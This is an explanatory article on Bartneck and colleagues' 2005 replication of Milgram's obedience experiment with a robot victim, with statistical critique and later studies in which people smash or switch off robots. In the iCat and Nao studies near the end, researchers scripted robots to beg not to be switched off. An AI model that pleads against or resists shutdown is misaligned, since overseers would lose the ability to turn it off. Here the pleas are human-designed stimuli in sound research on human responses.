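# The Milgram obedience experiment with a robot victim (Bartneck and colleagues, 2005)

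## The 2005 experiment and the ideas it tested

In 2005 Christoph Bartneck and three co-authors at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot in place of the human victim. All 20 participants went up to the highest shock setting, 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's version of the experiment.

Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s measured how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when a scientist told them to. In *Robot Abuse* (2005), Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues at Eindhoven used his method to look for the limits of the *media equation*, the claim by the researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass that people respond socially to computers and other media much as they respond to people.

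### The media equation

In their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass argued that people respond socially to computers that give social signals, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. They gave an evolutionary explanation: for nearly all of human history, anything that talked, praised or complained was alive, and usually human, so the brain never needed a separate way of dealing with machines that do the same.

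*Computers as social actors* (CASA), the research programme behind the claim, tests social rules one at a time to see whether they carry over to machines. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) lists some of the results: people rated a computer more favourably when it was on their team, preferred computers that flattered them, and thought a machine with a female voice was the better expert on love and relationships. The usual explanation is that such behaviour is *mindless*. People learn scripts for familiar social situations, such as ordering a beer, and a machine with enough social cues triggers a script before they consider whether it fits. The theory has never made clear how many cues are enough.

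The classic example is politeness. People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party asks. In 1994, Nass and his colleagues tested whether people treat computers the same way. A desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a multiple-choice test and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer's performance on that same computer, and ten others did so on an identical computer in another room. Those who used the same computer gave it a higher average rating (5.6) than those who used the other one (4.5).

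Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated this experiment with 132 people and did not find the effect; both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may occur only while a technology is new, since hardly anyone in the early 1990s had met a computer that behaved socially. People today may also assume that any two computers share data, so the participants could have been polite in both rooms. Tests with robots have also produced evidence against the theory. The replication database FORRT, under *Are People Polite to Computers?*, lists a 2020 study that failed to find a similar effect with robots, and *One size fits all?* (2026) found that people did not show robots the consideration that they show one another. Some researchers still apply the theory to newer machines. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*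 (2026), for instance, predicts that it will hold for chatbots because they are still new.

Most of this criticism came after 2005. When the Eindhoven group began its experiment, dozens of studies supported the media equation, and a robot with a face, a body and a voice looked like a very good case for it. Few people in 2005 had ever talked to a robot, so if Heyselaar is right about novelty, the social response should have been strong.

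### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the original procedure. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area for what he told them was a study of memory and learning. Each man met a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant, whom he took for another volunteer but who worked for Milgram. The two drew slips from a hat to decide who would be the *teacher* and who the *learner*. Both slips had "Teacher" on them, and the accountant always played the learner, so the participant was always the teacher. The teacher then saw the learner strapped into an "electric chair" with an electrode on his wrist.

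The teacher read a list of word pairs aloud, then repeated the first word of each pair with four possible partners, and the learner chose one by pressing a switch. The teacher had to give a shock for every wrong answer, each one step stronger than the last. The shock generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels above them ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The learner received no shocks and followed a schedule of about three wrong answers to each right one. Each teacher had good reason to believe the shocks were real, because he had felt a real 45-volt shock on his own wrist before the lesson began.

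When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used a *prod*, a scripted sentence urging him to go on. The experimenter had to use the four prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. If he continued, the experimenter started again with the first prod the next time he hesitated. The teacher's score was the last shock he gave, and *full obedience* meant continuing to the last setting, 450 volts.

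In this first version, the learner sat in the next room and made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the set-up predicted that about 1 person in 100 would continue to the maximum shock, but 26 of the 40 men did. Milgram later varied the arrangement, and his third condition, *Proximity*, put teacher and learner in the same room. The Eindhoven group copied this condition, and the 40% figure comes from it.

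### From politeness to cruelty

Bartneck and colleagues began from the everyday observation that at some point the social illusion breaks, and people switch a machine off, sell it or tear it apart with a clear conscience. *Exploring the Abuse of Robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008), a later article on the same experiment, gives the example of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Owners switch Aibo off when it bores them, which nobody could do to a real dog. The researchers thought they had to go far outside normal conduct to find the point where the illusion breaks, so they turned to cruelty. Experiments on cruelty to human beings raise ethical problems, but Milgram had already supplied results for human victims.

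If the media equation holds completely for robots, people should be as cruel to a robot as to a human being. So if people are crueler to the robot, the media equation does not hold completely.

The word "completely" makes the Eindhoven test much stricter than the politeness experiment. The politeness experiment compared one computer with another and had no human tutor, so it could only show whether people applied a social rule at all. For the media equation to pass the Eindhoven test, people must be as cruel to a robot as they are to a person. It could fail that test even if people still responded to robots socially in many other ways.

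Cruelty to a machine counts against the media equation only if it exceeds what a human victim would suffer, so the experiment's results must be compared with Milgram's. Cruelty alone is consistent with the theory, since someone who treats a computer as a person may well insult it as one. The call for papers for *Abuse* (2005), the INTERACT 2005 workshop where the group presented its results, listed the media equation among the possible causes of abuse.

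### The session in Eindhoven

The 20 participants were students or employees of the university, and each received five euros. Each participant sat at a table in the university's UseLab, facing the robot, and used a console to set the voltage and give the shocks. Cables ran from the console to the robot. The robot could express emotions on its face and shake its arms, and its movements grew stronger as the voltage rose. It spoke through a loudspeaker in a synthesized voice.

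The experimenter explained that the robot had a new "emotional learning algorithm" that was sensitive to electricity. The participant had to teach the robot 20 word combinations and give it a shock for every mistake, adding 15 volts each time. Before the first shock, the experimenter in Eindhoven also told participants to continue the shocks even if the robot refused to go on. Milgram's experimenter said something similar only if a teacher objected that the learner wanted to stop.

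Like Milgram's story about punishment and memory, this cover story gave the shocks a purpose. But it also meant that participants could interpret the robot's protests either as signs of distress in a machine with something like feelings, or as the output of an algorithm that learned through electricity and was working as its makers intended.

As the voltage rose, the robot began to plead. According to Bartneck and colleagues, its words and movements followed Milgram's scripts, though the line "My circuits cannot handle the voltage" was plainly adapted for a robot. The robot also said "Please, please stop," as a human learner might, complained that the shocks were hurting it, and refused to go on with the experiment.

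The experimenter stayed in the room throughout. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them three times to continue. The session ended if the participant still refused, or when they reached 450 volts, and the researchers recorded the voltage of the last shock. The paper does not give the wording of the urgings or specify whether the count of three started again each time a participant gave way, as Milgram's sequence of prods did. It also does not explain how a list of 20 combinations could lead to 450 volts. Starting from 15 volts, that takes 30 mistakes, so participants presumably went through the list more than once, as Milgram's teachers did.

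All 20 participants went to 450 volts, so the researchers' only measurement was the same for everyone. The researchers describe how participants behaved before that point in just one sentence, reporting that they "showed compassion for the robot" but gave in every time the experimenter pressed them to continue.

That sentence is important, but the paper has no data to support it. The paper has no measure of compassion, and it does not report how many participants tried to stop, at what voltage they first hesitated, or how many urgings they needed. Its results therefore do not distinguish a participant who continued without hesitating from one who gave in only at the third urging. Milgram kept much fuller records. He taped most of his sessions, timed the shocks and took notes on unusual behaviour, so he could report, for instance, that 14 of his 40 teachers broke into nervous laughter or smiling.

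Milgram also asked his teachers afterwards how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner. On a scale that went up to 14, for "extremely painful", their answers averaged 13.42. Bartneck and colleagues report no such question, so it is impossible to tell whether their participants thought the robot could feel anything. This leaves two possible explanations for the result. The participants may have gone to 450 volts because they thought the robot couldn't be hurt, or they may have felt sorry for it and obeyed anyway, as many of Milgram's teachers did with a man. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other humans, which fits the first explanation better, but their remark about compassion fits the second. Compassion for a robot is a social response, which the media equation predicts. If the remark is accurate, the participants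 may have felt a social response to the robot even though the voltages they gave don't show it.

### Publication and name

The group presented the work at two workshops in 2005. *Cruelty towards robots* (Rosalia, Menges and colleagues, 2005) described it at a meeting in Göteborg, Sweden, on designing robots for everyday use. Its first two authors, Chioke Rosalia and Rutger Menges, were then students at Eindhoven, and Bartneck is listed last. (The copy of *Robot Abuse* on Bartneck's website reverses Rosalia's names, so Rosalia also appears as "Chioke, R.") *Cruelty towards robots* reached the same conclusion in milder words, saying that the media equation applies to dealings between people and robots only "to a certain degree".

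*Robot Abuse* appeared in the proceedings of "Abuse: the darker side of human-computer interaction", a workshop held in Rome on 12 September 2005. Antonella De Angeli, Sheryl Brahnam and Peter Wallis organised it to discuss why people lose their tempers with computers and insult conversational programs, and how software should respond. They asked for four-page papers, and *Robot Abuse* fills exactly four pages, which may explain some of the missing detail.

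A second workshop followed in Montreal in 2006, and the two workshops led to a special issue of the journal *Interaction Studies*. Its call for papers, *Misuse And Abuse Of Interactive Technologies*, lists Bartneck as one of four guest editors. Bartneck and Hu published their article there in 2008, with the Eindhoven study as Experiment 1, followed by a new experiment in which participants destroyed small robots with a hammer. The three original co-authors appear only in the acknowledgements.

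Bartneck and Hu's 2008 account of Experiment 1 repeats the 2005 account nearly word for word and adds no new data, but its claims are more careful. They call the experiment "exploratory". In 2005 the result was said to show that the media equation "has its limits", whereas in 2008 they write that it "may have" limits. They also compare the study's participants with Milgram's, instead of making the comparison about people in general. Finally, they concede a possible *ceiling effect*, in which the scale stops too low to record stronger responses. Participants might have gone past 450 volts if the console had allowed it.

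Bartneck and colleagues offer two explanations for why the media equation might have a limit. Either it does not cover the abuse of machines, or a robot is a "social actor" in a different sense from a person. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it tested only one kind of behaviour and recorded nothing about how the participants saw the robot.

*Robot abuse*, a term in the title of the 2005 Rome paper, has come to mean treatment of a robot that would count as aggression if done to a person. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) reports that Brščić and colleagues credited the paper in 2015 with the first use of the term. Harris agrees, at least for research on human-robot interaction. Until about 2013, according to Harris, neither the Rome paper nor the 2008 article had more than a handful of citations.

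## How far the comparison with human and virtual victims holds

Bartneck and colleagues were right to compare their robot with Milgram's Proximity condition, in which 16 of 40 participants obeyed fully, because participants in Eindhoven also had their victim in the room. Milgram's best-known figure, the 65% of men who obeyed fully, comes from his first version, in which the learner was in the next room.

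### Milgram's results by condition

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment between August 1961 and May 1962. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant continuing to the maximum shock. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went that far, but the rate varied widely between versions, partly because of the teacher's distance from the learner. Out of 40 teachers in each version, 26 obeyed fully when the learner was in the next room and did not cry out, 25 when they could hear him, 16 when he was in the same room, and 12 when they had to hold his hand to the shock plate.

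Changes to the teacher's task had larger effects. When participants only read out the words and someone else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When participants could choose the shock level themselves, only 1 of 40 went to 450 volts. Full obedience thus ranged from 2.5% to 92.5% even though the victim was always human, so a robot experiment that departs from Milgram's procedure might get a different result for reasons unrelated to the robot.

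Haslam and colleagues also found that factors involving the experimenter and factors involving the learner predicted obedience about equally well. The last shock a participant gives therefore depends on both how hard the experimenter pushes and how much the participant minds hurting the victim.

### The statistics

Bartneck and colleagues compared the average last shock given to the robot, 450 volts, with the average given to Milgram's learner, 315 volts. Their analysis of variance, which compares the difference between group averages with the spread within the groups, gave F(1, 58) = 22.352, p < .001. The 58 is the number of participants minus the number of groups, so the test included 60 people: the 20 in Eindhoven and Milgram's 40. Milgram's teachers were therefore a *historical control*, a comparison group taken from an earlier study rather than tested alongside the new group.

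This test doesn't suit the data because it assumes that scores vary about equally in both groups, and everyone in the robot group had the same score. The reported F value implies a standard deviation of about 127 volts among Milgram's 40 teachers, against zero in Eindhoven. Haslam and colleagues counted how many teachers reached 450 volts instead of comparing voltages, because the points at which Milgram's teachers stopped are so irregularly distributed.

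The same calculation can test whether the robot victim made a difference. If it made none, the 36 people who obeyed fully (20 in Eindhoven and 16 at Yale) would be spread at random over the 60 participants. The chance that all 20 people in the robot group would obey fully is then C(40,16) / C(60,36), or about 1.7 in a million. Adding the outcomes in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely gives p = 0.0000023. Even compared with Milgram's first version, in which 26 of 40 obeyed fully, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.002.

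All 20 participants obeyed, but as many as one in six such people might refuse to go on shocking the robot. If a share r would refuse, the chance of 20 participants in a row obeying is (1 − r)^20, which falls to 2.5% when r is 16.8%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Even with that many refusals, 83% would obey, whereas the interval for obedience in Milgram's Proximity condition is about 25% to 57%.

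Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference. The historical control is a much bigger problem, because the two groups took part in different experiments. The comparison can isolate the effect of the robot only if everything else in Eindhoven was close enough to the Proximity condition. When somebody else gave the shocks to a human victim, 37 of Milgram's 40 participants obeyed to the end, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 20 of 20 who did so with the robot (p = 0.54).

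### What changed besides the victim

The experiments took place more than four decades apart and in different countries. Milgram recruited from the general public, whereas Bartneck and colleagues tested students and employees of a technical university in Eindhoven, on campus. These participants probably knew more than most people about how robots work and may have had more faith in laboratory research. Bartneck and colleagues do not report the participants' ages or sex.

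Some differences should have made it easier to refuse in Eindhoven. The experimenter there urged participants three times. Milgram's experimenter had four prods and, according to Haslam and colleagues, tape recordings show that he often went beyond them. In Milgram's Proximity condition the learner sat close behind the teacher, while the robot faced its teacher, who could hardly avoid seeing it shake. But the Eindhoven experimenter told participants in advance to ignore any refusal by the robot, which probably made it easier to continue.

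A later experiment with a human learner gives some idea of how much the four decades between Milgram's study and the robot study matter. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated one of the versions with the learner in another room with 70 American adults, but went only as far as 150 volts, where the learner first protests. Most of Milgram's teachers who passed that point (79%) had continued to the end. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go past it, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's.

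Doliński and colleagues ran a similar test in Poland with 80 people aged 18 to 69. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reported in 2017 that 90% pressed the highest of ten buttons. Smith (2017), in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing*, explains that the researchers used ten levels because few of Milgram's teachers had stopped after the tenth. This replication and Burger's make it unlikely that people had become much more or less obedient by 2005. But neither can replace the missing Dutch control group. Burger's learner was in another room, and both experiments ended after ten of Milgram's 30 steps, so they are weak evidence of how many people today would give 450 volts to someone sitting beside them.

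Some of Milgram's own participants may also have suspected that the learner was unhurt. If so, the 40% doesn't reliably measure what people will do to a human being. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed that they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that the data came from 656 questionnaires and that the believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

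Participants filled in those questionnaires afterwards, so some who had gone to 450 volts may have claimed doubts to excuse themselves. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) also reject the idea that most participants saw through the deception. They argue in *True believers* that this idea fits poorly with how people behaved in Milgram's experiments and their many replications, and with how participants described the experience.

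If Perry and colleagues are right, less than 40% of the teachers would have obeyed if all of them had believed the man was being hurt, and the gap between man and robot would be even wider. Their finding also suggests why the gap exists, since people are more willing to continue when they think nobody is being hurt, even with a human victim, and almost anyone might think that when the victim is a robot.

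### Learners that existed only on a screen

In July and August 2005, shortly before the Eindhoven group presented its results in Rome, researchers at University College London tested how people behave when they know the victim is not real. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) describes how staff and students sat in a room with images projected on its walls and floor. The learner was a computer-generated woman of about 30, visible behind a partition. She gave 20 wrong answers, and after each one the participant had to turn up a dial and press a button that supposedly shocked her.

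Twenty-three participants could see and hear the virtual woman throughout. She showed growing discomfort, complained that she had "never agreed to this", and at one point shouted that the experiment should stop. At the second-to-last shock, her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. Another 11 participants met her for only a few seconds, after which she answered by text and never protested.

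All 11 people in the text group gave every shock. In the visible group, 17 of 23 did, three stopped one shock short, and three stopped after 18, 16 and 9 shocks. The researchers had excluded another person from this group, who quit after five shocks. The difference in how many people gave every shock could easily be due to chance (an exact test gives p = 0.15). But 12 of the 23 said afterwards that they had wanted to stop, compared with 1 of the 11, a significant difference (p = 0.0097). Five of the 12 knew Milgram's work well, though such knowledge had no significant effect on wanting to stop.

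Participants who could see and hear the learner also reacted physically. Their skin conductance, which rises with arousal, was higher around the shocks than the text group's, and the difference was clearer on the later shocks, as her distress grew. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 74 at the start of the lesson and 78 at the end. The text group's rose from 78 to 82, then fell to 79 by the end. Both groups made the same movements and heard the same buzz, so neither can explain the difference.

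Some of the participants' behaviour is hard to explain unless they were responding to the virtual learner as a person. When she stared silently instead of answering the 28th question, participants who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the answer wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of those who could see her read the question out again. Two later admitted that they had stressed the correct answers to help her, and one woman had to keep reminding herself that the scene was virtual. Slater and colleagues distinguish between *explicit* knowledge that no one was being hurt, which every participant had, and an *implicit* sense that their actions were causing distress.

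In the virtual-victim experiment, the text group neither saw the learner nor received any protests from her, so it is unclear whether her appearance, her voice or her complaints produced the reaction. Still, both groups took part in the same laboratory under the same instructions, and the researchers recorded what people felt and did leading up to the last shock. The Eindhoven robot experiment had no comparison group tested under the same conditions, and its researchers did not record these reactions.

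Bartneck and Hu misreported this study in 2008, writing that 17 of 20 participants gave the highest shock. They later added a correction to the copy of their paper on Bartneck's website, giving the figures as 17 of 23 participants with the visible learner and all of those with the hidden one. They also described the robot experiment as a way to confirm what Slater's results suggested, although the Eindhoven group had presented it more than a year before those results came out.

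In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018), Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues returned to the Proximity condition with an improved virtual learner, a young man in a university sweatshirt. They tested 40 male students, six of whom asked to quit. The experimenter used only the first of Milgram's prods, "Please continue".

| Victim | Response to hesitation | Gave every shock |
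|---|---|---|
| Man in the same room (Milgram) | Four prods | 16 of 40 |
| Robot (Bartneck and colleagues) | Three urgings | 20 of 20 |
| Virtual woman, seen and heard (Slater and colleagues) | Request to continue, with a reminder that they could stop | 17 of 23 |
| Virtual man (Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues) | First prod only | 34 of 40 |

People obeyed far more often with virtual victims than with Milgram's learner, even though the experimenters pushed them less. The virtual learners looked human, so a victim does not have to look mechanical for obedience to be high. It seems to be enough that people know the victim is artificial. There is also no good evidence that people treated the robot worse than the virtual man. All 20 participants obeyed with the robot and 34 of 40 did with the virtual man, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

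The 2018 experiment was mainly about what people do while they obey. The researchers measured how loudly participants read out the correct answer compared with the wrong ones. Participants emphasised the correct answer more than a comparison group of 20 men who read the same lists with no learner present. They also hesitated longer before the last shocks. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues conclude that people give shocks despite still caring about the learner. The comparison group took part later and was older on average, so this too is an imperfect control, but the finding agrees with what Slater and colleagues saw in 2005.

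### What follows for the media equation

The experiments with virtual learners count against one of the Eindhoven group's explanations, that the media equation does not cover abuse. People in those experiments hesitated, helped the learner and became stressed while giving the shocks. The group's alternative explanation, that a robot is a different sort of social actor, is more plausible, but it is too vague to test until someone specifies the difference.

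The simplest explanation is that participants knew the robot could feel nothing. If so, their behaviour was much less cruel than the voltages suggest. But the result would still conflict with the strict media equation, which is supposed to hold even when people know they are dealing with a machine, because that knowledge would account for the difference between 40% and 100% obedience.

Another possible explanation is that participants felt they had permission to damage the robot. Bartneck and Hu point out that someone who regards a robot as a machine should have little difficulty in damaging it if its owner agrees. In Eindhoven the apparent owner was in the room, asking for the shocks. An experimenter has no comparable right to give permission on behalf of a man strapped into a chair. Participants might also have assumed that no laboratory would let a visitor wreck its equipment, and that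 the robot was built to take 450 volts. Either thought could lead someone who felt sorry for the robot to carry on. Repeating the experiment with a robot that belonged to somebody else, who had not agreed to the shocks, would help to separate concern for the robot from respect for its owner.

Belief in the research may also have influenced the participants. Several of the researchers behind the 2018 study argue that Milgram's teachers continued because they identified with science and thought the experiment worthwhile, an explanation they call *engaged followership*. The Eindhoven participants worked or studied at a technical university and thought they were helping to train a new algorithm, so they had more reason than most people to want the session to succeed.

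The ceiling effect that Bartneck and Hu conceded is a lesser threat to the comparison with Milgram, because it cannot create a difference between 100% and 40%. But it makes the experiment a poor way to compare robots with one another. In 2005 Bartneck and colleagues proposed to test next whether people would go as far with a more human-like robot. If all 20 participants also gave that robot the maximum shock, nobody could tell whether its appearance made no difference or the scale was too short to show one.

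The Eindhoven participants reportedly showed compassion for the robot, which supports the weaker claim that people respond socially to machines. Their obedience does not undermine that claim, since Milgram's teachers sweated, trembled and groaned, and many of them still gave a man 450 volts. But compassion is not enough to support the strict claim that people treat robots the same as people. Of Milgram's 40 teachers, 24 refused to go on hurting a man, while nobody refused for the robot. This is evidence against the strict claim, even allowing for the historical control. The measured evidence for the weaker claim comes from the virtual learners.

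*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, found a similar pattern. It covered 162 studies that compared how people deal with a human partner and with an artificial one, such as a robot, a chatbot or a virtual character. It included only studies in which both partners played the same role and performed equally well, a kind of control that the Eindhoven experiment lacked. People trusted artificial partners about as much as human ones, adapted to them to a similar degree and performed as well with them. But they were less generous and helpful towards artificial partners, and showed less moral concern for them.

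Zhou and colleagues also describe the *threshold model of social influence*, which fits the obedience experiments well. According to this theory, people in virtual settings have the same automatic reactions whether they believe they are dealing with a human or a machine, but their deliberate social responses are stronger towards humans. In an obedience experiment, a racing heart is an automatic reaction and walking out is a deliberate one.

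The evidence for the weaker claim now depends on the machine. Heyselaar's failure to replicate the politeness result counts against the original theory, which held that experience with computers would not change the response. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) starts from that failure and examines which features, such as a name, an avatar or a personality, make people treat a computer as a social actor again. Heyselaar's result covers only politeness, and nobody has repeated the Eindhoven experiment with people who are used to talking to machines. The review by Zhou and colleagues doesn't fill that gap, because their literature search ended in February 2024, before the most capable of today's chatbots and AI agents existed.

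## Later experiments in which people damage, punish or switch off a robot

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2005 shock experiment with a comparison group, human or otherwise, alongside the robot. The Eindhoven result still rests on the original 20 participants, and Harris describes the experiment as only a partial replication of Milgram. Experiments in human-robot interaction are often small, laboratories use different robots and procedures, and researchers seldom repeat one another's work closely enough to find out which results can be reproduced.

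In a later experiment by Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023), a robot gave the orders instead of receiving the shocks, and an actor played the learner. According to Science in Poland, 20 people took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor, and in both groups 90% pressed all ten buttons on the shock generator. This experiment included the side-by-side comparison that the Eindhoven one lacked, but it tested whether people would obey a robot, not whether they would spare one.

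### Killing a robot with a hammer

Bartneck's group changed the task instead of adding a comparison group. Everyone in the 2005 experiment had given the robot the highest shock, so the researchers looked for something worse and asked people to "kill" a robot with a hammer. They wanted to know whether people would be more reluctant to destroy a robot that seemed intelligent. *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007) first reported the experiment, and Bartneck and Hu described it again in 2008.

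The robot was a Crawling Microbug, a cheap toy that moves towards light. The "smart" version had both light sensors at full sensitivity and could follow a flashlight easily. For the "stupid" version, the researchers first turned one sensor down to medium, but 16 students who tried both versions saw no clear difference. They then turned that sensor down to its minimum, so the robot wandered more or less at random.

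The 25 participants were industrial design students at Eindhoven, aged 19 to 25. The experimenter told them the study was testing genetic algorithms, which would breed intelligent behaviour over generations of robots. Each student used a flashlight to play with a robot for three minutes. A laptop then reported that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. It showed the same result every time, even for the smart robot. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and said to kill the robot at once, before it could pass on its genes. If the student hesitated, the experimenter said that killing it was absolutely necessary for the study. The experimenter would give up only after three refusals in a row.

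Students hit the stupid robot 9.6 times on average and the smart one 3.4 times. The researchers analysed the logarithms of these counts, which gives less weight to a few very high numbers, and found a difference that was only just significant (F(1, 21) = 4.551, p = .045). The result is fragile. The counts varied widely, and the standard deviation for the stupid robot was also 9.6. A t-test on the untransformed counts, allowing for unequal spread and ignoring gender, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The researchers also tested two other measures, and the difference in hits would no longer be significant after a standard correction for three tests.

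Gender made the results harder to interpret. The researchers originally planned to compare 11 students who had the stupid robot with 14 who had the smart one. During the sessions, they noticed that women and men seemed to destroy the robots differently, so they added gender to the analysis. This divided the students into four small groups, with 5 women and 6 men who had the stupid robot, and 5 women and 9 men who had the smart one. (The web version of Bartneck and Hu's article misprints the last number as 6, which would make only 22 people.) The researchers could not test more students because they had run out of robots.

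Women hit the robot more often than men did, 8.1 times against 4.8, though the difference was not significant. Men broke it into significantly more pieces, 6.9 against 4.1. In the videos, the women seemed to the researchers to find the hammer harder to handle, perhaps for lack of practice.

A robot that received three times as many hits was not necessarily treated more cruelly or damaged more, because each student had to continue until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, which could take a few hard blows or many weak ones. Someone who felt sorry for the robot might tap it gently and need ten attempts, or might kill it with one blow to spare it suffering. Bartneck and Hu saw both patterns on the videos. The number of hits did not correlate significantly with the number of pieces the robot broke into, and the smart and stupid robots did not differ significantly on a five-level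 scale of damage (p = .625).

Bartneck and Hu also report that their formula, which used the numbers of hits and pieces, identified which version of the robot a student had been given in 76% of cases. They compare this with 50% for guessing, but always guessing "smart" would have been right 56% of the time. They also tested the formula on the same 25 students they had used to create it, which tends to make a formula look more accurate than it is.

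This time the researchers meant to measure how long the students hesitated and how often the experimenter had to urge them, neither of which the 2005 report gives. These might have been the most useful data, but the video camera failed to record sound for two thirds of the students. The researchers call it "embarrassing" that such a simple problem compromised the study.

In the few videos with sound, almost all the students giggled or laughed towards the end. Bartneck and Hu compare this to the nervous laughter of Milgram's teachers and take it as a sign of a real dilemma. Some students' comments, such as "The robot is innocent" and "This is inhumane!", support this interpretation. But being told to execute a toy insect with a hammer is also funny, so laughter alone is not enough to tell whether a student was torn or amused.

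Bartneck and Hu call their results "more an indication than a solid proof" and speculate that students saw the smart robot as "sort of alive". They also consider whether the smart robot just looked more expensive, since people would think harder about smashing a Fabergé egg than a chocolate one.

### Switching off the iCat

Hammering also used up a robot for every participant. For the next experiment, the group replaced the hammer with a switch. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, used the iCat, a 38-centimetre talking robot cat from Philips Research whose face can show happiness, surprise, anger and sadness. The title comes from the song that the computer HAL sings in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* while an astronaut disconnects it.

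Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden colour code, with the iCat as a partner. The researchers varied whether the robot's suggestions were intelligent or poor, and whether it asked politely to make a suggestion (agreeable) or insisted that it was its turn (disagreeable). Participants had already read in their instructions that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever.

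The experimenter left the room before the game and later used a walkie-talkie to tell the participant to switch the robot off. The robot immediately began to beg to stay on. To switch it off, the participant had to turn a dial. The robot's speech slowed as the dial turned, like HAL's in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and sped up again if the participant turned the dial back.

Forty-nine people took part, most of them connected with the university in Eindhoven. The researchers excluded 11, seven of them because a software error gave them the same puzzle over and over. All of the remaining 38 switched the robot off, but how long they took depended on how it had behaved:

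| iCat's behaviour | Participants | Average time to switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and agreeable | 8 | 34.5 seconds |
| Intelligent and disagreeable | 8 | 15.3 seconds |
| Unintelligent and agreeable | 11 | 17.7 seconds |
| Unintelligent and disagreeable | 11 | 11.8 seconds |

The often-quoted threefold difference is between the first and last rows, and the first row averages the times of only eight people, which varied widely. The robot's intelligence had a barely significant effect overall (p = .048), and its agreeableness had a somewhat clearer one (p = .015). The researchers advise treating the results "with great care".

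They interpret the delay as a sign of *perceived animacy*, or how alive the robot seemed. If it did not seem alive at all, they argue, switching it off would not matter. But the paper reports no separate measure of how alive people thought it was. The measured delay also began with the experimenter's order, so it included any time people spent listening to the robot's pleas, perhaps out of curiosity.

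Participants may have taken longer to switch off the intelligent robot because they felt they owed something to a partner that had helped them, a social rule that Reeves and Nass had already found people applying to computers. Enjoyment does not seem to explain the delay. Participants said they had enjoyed the game more with the unintelligent robot, probably because the puzzle was harder, yet they switched that robot off sooner.

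Some press accounts describe the experiment as closer to Milgram's than it was. KAZU (2013), a public radio station, carried a report in which a scientist "modeled on Milgram's" authority figure made clear that participants had to switch the robot off. In Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, an observing scientist forces them to do so. According to the paper, the experimenter was in another room, gave the order once and did not press anyone. Participants could have left the robot on, though the paper does not mention anyone telling them this.

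### A robot that objects, and a free choice

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, gave people an explicit choice about whether to switch off a robot. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students, whose average age was 23. Each person spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities with it and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta.

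For about half of the participants, the robot was social. It joked, talked about itself and said it was looking forward to its birthday. For the others it was functional, politely recording each answer and moving on. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker from a separate room, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nobody had mentioned this possibility before. In half of the sessions, the robot then cried out "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again". In the rest it was silent.

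Fourteen people left the robot on. They included 13 of the 43 who heard it object (30%) and one of the 42 who did not (2%), a statistically significant difference (p < .001). Whether the robot had been social or functional did not significantly affect this decision.

The 14 people who left the robot on explained why in writing, and some gave several reasons. Eight felt sorry for the robot because it had said it was afraid, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a choice. Two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. Most of these reasons concerned the robot's fear or wishes, which is the kind of social response that the media equation predicts. However, 30 of the 43 people who heard the same plea tried to switch the robot off, even though nobody insisted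 that they do so.

Those who did switch it off took 10.0 seconds on average if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. Horstmann and colleagues started timing after the robot had finished objecting, so these times are easier to interpret than those for the iCat. They had expected the longest delay when the social robot objected, but people took longest when the functional robot objected, averaging 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2 for the objecting social robot.

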